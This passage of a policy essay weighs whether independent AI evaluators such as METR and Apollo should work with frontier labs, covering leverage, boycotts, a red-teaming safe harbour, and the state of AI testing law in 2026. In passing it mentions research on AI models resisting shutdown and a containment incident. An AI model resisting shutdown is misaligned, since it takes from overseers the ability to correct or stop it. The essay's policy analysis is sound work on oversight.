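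Evidence may also fail to persuade anyone new. Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, argued that tests of whether AI can automate machine-learning research worry only people who already believe AI threatens humanity's survival. A commenter disputed this. Such work can at least get a senior politician's attention, as when Liam Byrne requested METR's unredacted assessment of Anthropic, which concerned this kind of automation. Some people who build the tests have doubts too. *Measuring is not enough anymore* is by someone who wrote one of METR's test tasks and is "less proud" of that work after seeing how people read research on general capabilities. It asks researchers to state whom an experiment should inform and what that audience will do with the result.

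Evaluators and their defenders support the last premise, about preparing for binding rules. METR says its top priority is the science of evaluation, and that it wants to build methods that governments, labs or other third parties could use. One defender on LessWrong described regulation as a chicken-and-egg problem, because it is hard to pass a rule before anyone knows how to carry it out. Another pointed to American drug regulation, which grew in stages. In 1962, after a disaster caused public outcry, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration much more power and made manufacturers prove that their drugs worked. Congress could do this partly because earlier laws had already set up the agency.

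The strongest objection is that early voluntary testing can make weak terms look normal, and lawmakers may copy those terms along with the testing methods. Labs choose their own evaluators under today's agreements, and each company will hire its own auditor under Illinois's audit law.

### The case against, and the argument on LessWrong

Critics of working with the labs argue that voluntary testing lends labs credibility, eases the pressure for regulation and absorbs scarce talent, and that a lab can end the testing if it harms the lab's interests. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes all of these points in some form. It says donors should put no more money into evaluation, and that it may be right to shut the existing work down.

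The adviser complains that evaluators lend labs credibility by displaying them as "partners", which in effect helps with the labs' public relations. The adviser also argues that outsiders take evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that the situation isn't urgent. A Google search for "extinction" found no results on the UK AI Security Institute's website, two on METR's and one on Apollo's. This is weak evidence of silence, since the essay also quotes METR on the need to detect "a significant risk of a global catastrophe", which most readers would find alarming. A better reply to the adviser is that evaluators can also damage a lab's credibility, as METR did when it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported a claim about automated research. Nobody has measured whether labs gain more from evaluators' praise than they lose from their criticism.

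A related complaint is that evaluators reverse the burden of proof. In the adviser's view, a company whose work might kill everyone should have to show that it won't, but evaluators let the company continue until somebody else shows that a particular model is dangerous. Yet the UK institute itself says that its tests are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe". A critic replied, correctly, that evaluators did not create this situation, because the law already puts the burden on people who want regulation. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports move part of the burden back to the company, because Anthropic has to make the case for safety and METR judges whether it has succeeded. But the adviser's main point still holds, because Anthropic didn't have to stop doing anything when METR found its case inadequate.

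The most important disagreement is about regulation. Apollo once published a plan for how its work would reduce risk. Two of the plan's assumptions were that regulations require independent audits and that they require action after worrying results. The adviser quotes both and objects that no such regulation exists. The critic lists laws in the EU, New York, Texas, California and South Korea, which shows that AI regulation exists but not that it meets Apollo's two assumptions. No American state yet has an audit requirement in force for frontier labs, and California's law does not itself require a developer to stop after a bad result. The EU is a better counterexample, because its code of practice calls for outside evaluations and the AI Act lets the European Commission require safeguards, or even a model's withdrawal, if an evaluation raises serious concern.

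The adviser also claims that evaluation has drawn effort away from passing such laws, but gives no example of a bill that failed for this reason. The essay says that evaluators' incentives sometimes favour joining the labs in opposing regulation, but doesn't name an evaluator that did so. A partly sympathetic commenter suggested that a culture able to get on with the labs might make useful laws less likely, but said the essay hadn't shown the connection. The critic claimed the opposite, that evaluators were often "quite instrumental" in getting laws passed, but gave no evidence either.

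New York's law suggests another obstacle, industry influence. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the original RAISE Act required yearly outside audits, but legislators removed the requirement after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. Illinois then passed an audit requirement, which Anthropic and OpenAI backed, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* Those two companies had more experience with outside evaluators than most of their competitors, which may have made audits seem less threatening. Or they may simply have preferred a law that checks companies against their own safety plans to a stricter one.

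The argument about talent depends on what evaluators would otherwise be doing. The adviser says evaluators use philanthropic and public money to test models for the labs for free, and suggests that donors and staff consider ControlAI, or similar campaigns by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI. ControlAI competes with evaluators for donors, so the adviser has an interest in giving this advice. The testing isn't always free either, since Apollo generally charges for it. A good test engineer may be a poor lobbyist, so closing METR wouldn't give campaigners dozens of capable new staff. A commenter suggested a more realistic alternative, arguing that the money would have done more good at Palisade, a research group known for a report on AI models resisting shutdown. Such research needs skills similar to METR's but much less cooperation from the labs.

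The adviser reports that insiders "can't say or do anything publicly against AI Corporations" without losing access. The sources are anonymous, so readers can't check this. It is consistent with METR's admission that the need for good relationships affected its four-company report. But METR has publicly criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI and still works with them, so the claim is too strong in METR's case. It may be true of smaller groups that a lab could drop without anyone noticing.

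The exchange also included a dispute about friendships. The adviser had mentioned that the former head of safety at the US government's institute once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive. One commenter called this innuendo, since it was nine years ago, and wanted evidence that it had affected any decision. Another thought that evaluators and lab staff belong to the same social group and tend to share its blind spots, so a competent evaluator from outside it would be valuable. That suggestion is useful even to someone who trusts every current evaluator.

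### The threat to walk away

An evaluator that dislikes a lab's terms can threaten to leave. The threat is credible only if the evaluator would rather leave than accept the terms, and it works only if the lab would rather improve the terms than lose the evaluator.

Suppose an evaluator values its present access at 4 points, better access at 6, and the work it could do elsewhere at 3. If the lab refuses to improve the terms, the evaluator would lose a point by leaving, so the lab can safely ignore a threat to leave. If the other work were worth 5 points, the evaluator would leave. Money from donors and a good programme of research on public models therefore make the threat more credible. A public commitment to minimum terms also helps, since breaking it would damage the evaluator's reputation.

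An evaluator that stops working with a lab loses its view of unreleased models and may miss the next serious problem. It also loses the staff contacts and knowledge of internal systems that made its earlier work possible, as well as income if it charges the lab. METR takes no fee, so it would lose less money by leaving than Accenture or Apollo would, but its research depends heavily on access to the labs. Apollo took part in OpenAI's pilot although the terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. That may well have been the right choice, but the labs also learned from it that Apollo would accept less than it asked for.

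A credible threat to withdraw may still fail if the lab can easily replace the evaluator. When METR chose not to test GPT-5.5, OpenAI had five other outside testers. If METR had stayed away in protest, OpenAI could have released the model anyway.

Evaluators can change this by acting together. Suppose a lab works with four evaluators. Having at least one respected evaluator is worth 10 points to the lab, and each extra one adds 1, so all four are worth 13. Giving all four better access would lose the lab 5 points.

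| Evaluators who leave | Lab's loss | Cheaper for the lab to improve terms for all? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 2 | No |
| 3 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 13 | Yes |

In this invented example, a boycott by three of the four evaluators fails. The lab also has a strong reason to offer the fourth a private deal, because it would lose another 10 points if that evaluator left. Each evaluator would gain from a joint boycott, but has reason to worry that one of the others will accept the lab's offer.

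Real evaluators are not close to a boycott. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter sets minimum conditions, but its signatories did not promise to refuse work that fails to meet them, and staff of several evaluators signed only in a personal capacity. A large consultancy might replace any evaluators that left. Commercial evaluators would also need legal advice, since competition law can forbid competing firms from jointly refusing to deal with a customer. A more modest agreement might be easier to keep. For example, evaluators could all promise to publish their access terms, so that the public could see which lab offered the worst terms.

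A lab's public promises also give evaluators some leverage. Anthropic announced METR's access, so METR could embarrass the company by leaving and explaining why. The threat is much weaker if the evaluator's contract prevents it from giving a reason, or if the lab has the right to end the arrangement without announcing it and does so first.

### Testing without an invitation

Researchers can study released models under the ordinary terms of service, without a separate agreement with the company. But those terms may forbid tests that a safety researcher needs to run, such as trying to get a model to produce dangerous instructions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that the rules companies use to deter misuse also discourage good-faith research, because researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. It also argues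 that companies' own access programmes are an inadequate substitute for independent access, partly because the company decides who gets in.

Their proposal has two parts. A legal safe harbour would be a company's promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. A criminal could also claim to be doing research, so the company could let universities or other independent bodies vet researchers, or let researchers appeal against a suspension. Independent vetting is better than leaving the decision to the company, which might exclude its harshest critics.

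A safe harbour would let a much wider range of people test models, including some with no contacts at the labs and no prospect of a job there. They could publish without asking permission, and a lab that suspended them over an embarrassing finding would be breaking a public promise. Their testing could replace much of what evaluators do with released models. It couldn't replace tests of models in internal use or inspections of a lab's monitoring, and testers would still have to work with the model's safeguards on.

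Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree not to retaliate against independent outside evaluators over their tests or publications, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. A law protecting safety research could also cover companies that don't sign.

### Government institutes

A government institute can bring in people with security clearances and doesn't need a lab's money, so it could replace private evaluators for tests that involve classified knowledge of weapons or hacking. But the UK institute depends on agreements with the labs for access to unreleased models, recruits staff from the labs, and belongs to a government that wants the industry to grow. The institute's partnership with Google DeepMind is part of a wider collaboration on "accelerating safe and beneficial AI progress". It may find it hard to criticise a company that its ministers want to work with.

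The American arrangement is more secretive. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which companies can give the government early access to models with advanced cyber abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that classified benchmarks determine which models qualify, and that participating companies then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors between the companies and the agencies. These centres don't rely on developers for funding and already have secure facilities. This would give the agencies a second technical opinion, but the public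 still wouldn't see the results unless someone declassified them.

The administration finished the framework for this testing in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A secret test may protect the country from a dangerous model, but it can't replace a public report because voters can't use it to judge the lab or the government.

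### What the law requires in December 2026

No law in force in the United States requires a frontier lab to let an independent outsider test its models. The EU comes closest, through a code that companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. The Act still binds companies that decline to sign.

| Measure | Status | Is outside testing required? | Who chooses the tester? | Access owed | What the company must publish |
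|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Applies to companies that signed | Yes, with exceptions | The company | Adequate access, information and time | Summaries of its safety framework and model reports, where needed to reduce risk |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | The company, if it uses one | None specified | Its framework, summaries of risk assessments, and how far outside evaluators were involved |
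| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No | The company, if it uses one | None specified | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No, but yearly compliance audits start in 2028 | The company retains the auditor | Unredacted documents, for the audit | Its framework, transparency reports and audit summaries |
| Federal order of June 2026 | Voluntary | No | The government does the testing | Up to 30 days with qualifying models, if the company takes part | None specified |

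The EU makes an exception for companies that can't find a suitable evaluator, and evaluators are so scarce that a company could claim it truthfully. Voluntary work can add competent evaluators, which makes the exception harder to claim. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing the code with American state bills, says the model report includes independent external evaluations and security reviews. The full report goes to the EU's AI Office, so officials can see more than the public.

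Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says New York dropped its audit requirement and adopted California's disclosure rules. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, the audit reports would have been published with redactions, and the government could have seen the full version. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's own expert group had recommended outside audits, but neither state's final law includes them.

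*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* objects that the law leaves third-party assessment almost entirely up to the developer, and argues that it should be mandatory. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) instead defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one against requiring some outside testing, since a law could let an agency choose the methods and update them every few months.

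Illinois's audits will be mandatory but will only check companies against their own frameworks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum first penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue even for the smallest company the audits cover, which would have revenue just above $500 million, so bad publicity would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

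Federal politics could stop state audits before they begin. Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The June executive order relies on cooperation and disclaims any power to license models (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*). *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Skadden, 2026) suggests that the order could still become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

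A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would go further than Illinois by requiring audits twice a year. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still awaiting committee work in late August. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face incident, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). That incident is some evidence for the adviser's critics, because outside investigators helped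 explain to the public what had happened. But the break-in was dramatic enough to get a legislator's attention without them.

Unlike a voluntary agreement, a legal duty can force a company to let in a tester it doesn't want. But it can't supply people who know how to do the testing, and a badly written duty may produce only a yearly formality.

### When each side would be right

Collaboration makes most sense for an organisation that can publish criticism without the lab's approval and tell readers what it was not allowed to see. The organisation should also have enough money and other worthwhile work to be able to end the collaboration. Supporters of collaboration would have a much stronger case if they could name a dangerous training run or release that a lab stopped because of an outsider's findings. Without such an example, they would need to show that legislators or the public used an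 outsider's findings to make a lab act.

An organisation whose main strength is campaigning has more to lose from working with the labs. If it learned something alarming under a confidentiality agreement, it might be barred from publicising something it would otherwise have worked out independently. It can probably do more good by using published evaluations in its campaigns, as the adviser says ControlAI has sometimes done.

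The case against collaboration would succeed more generally if legislators rejected mandatory testing because voluntary testing already existed, or if evaluators opposed a good law to protect their access. It would also succeed if labs began to drop evaluators after harsh reports and the remaining evaluators became quieter. Supporting the argument about talent would require evidence that people who left evaluation did more to reduce the danger afterwards.

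Illinois will be a fairly direct test of the claim that voluntary work prepares for binding rules. If auditors there in 2028 use methods that METR, Apollo and others developed, and find violations that the companies have to fix, the voluntary testing will have been useful preparation. If the companies instead hire lenient auditors to confirm that they followed undemanding plans, the adviser will have grounds to say that the labs learned more from the voluntary testing than the regulators did.
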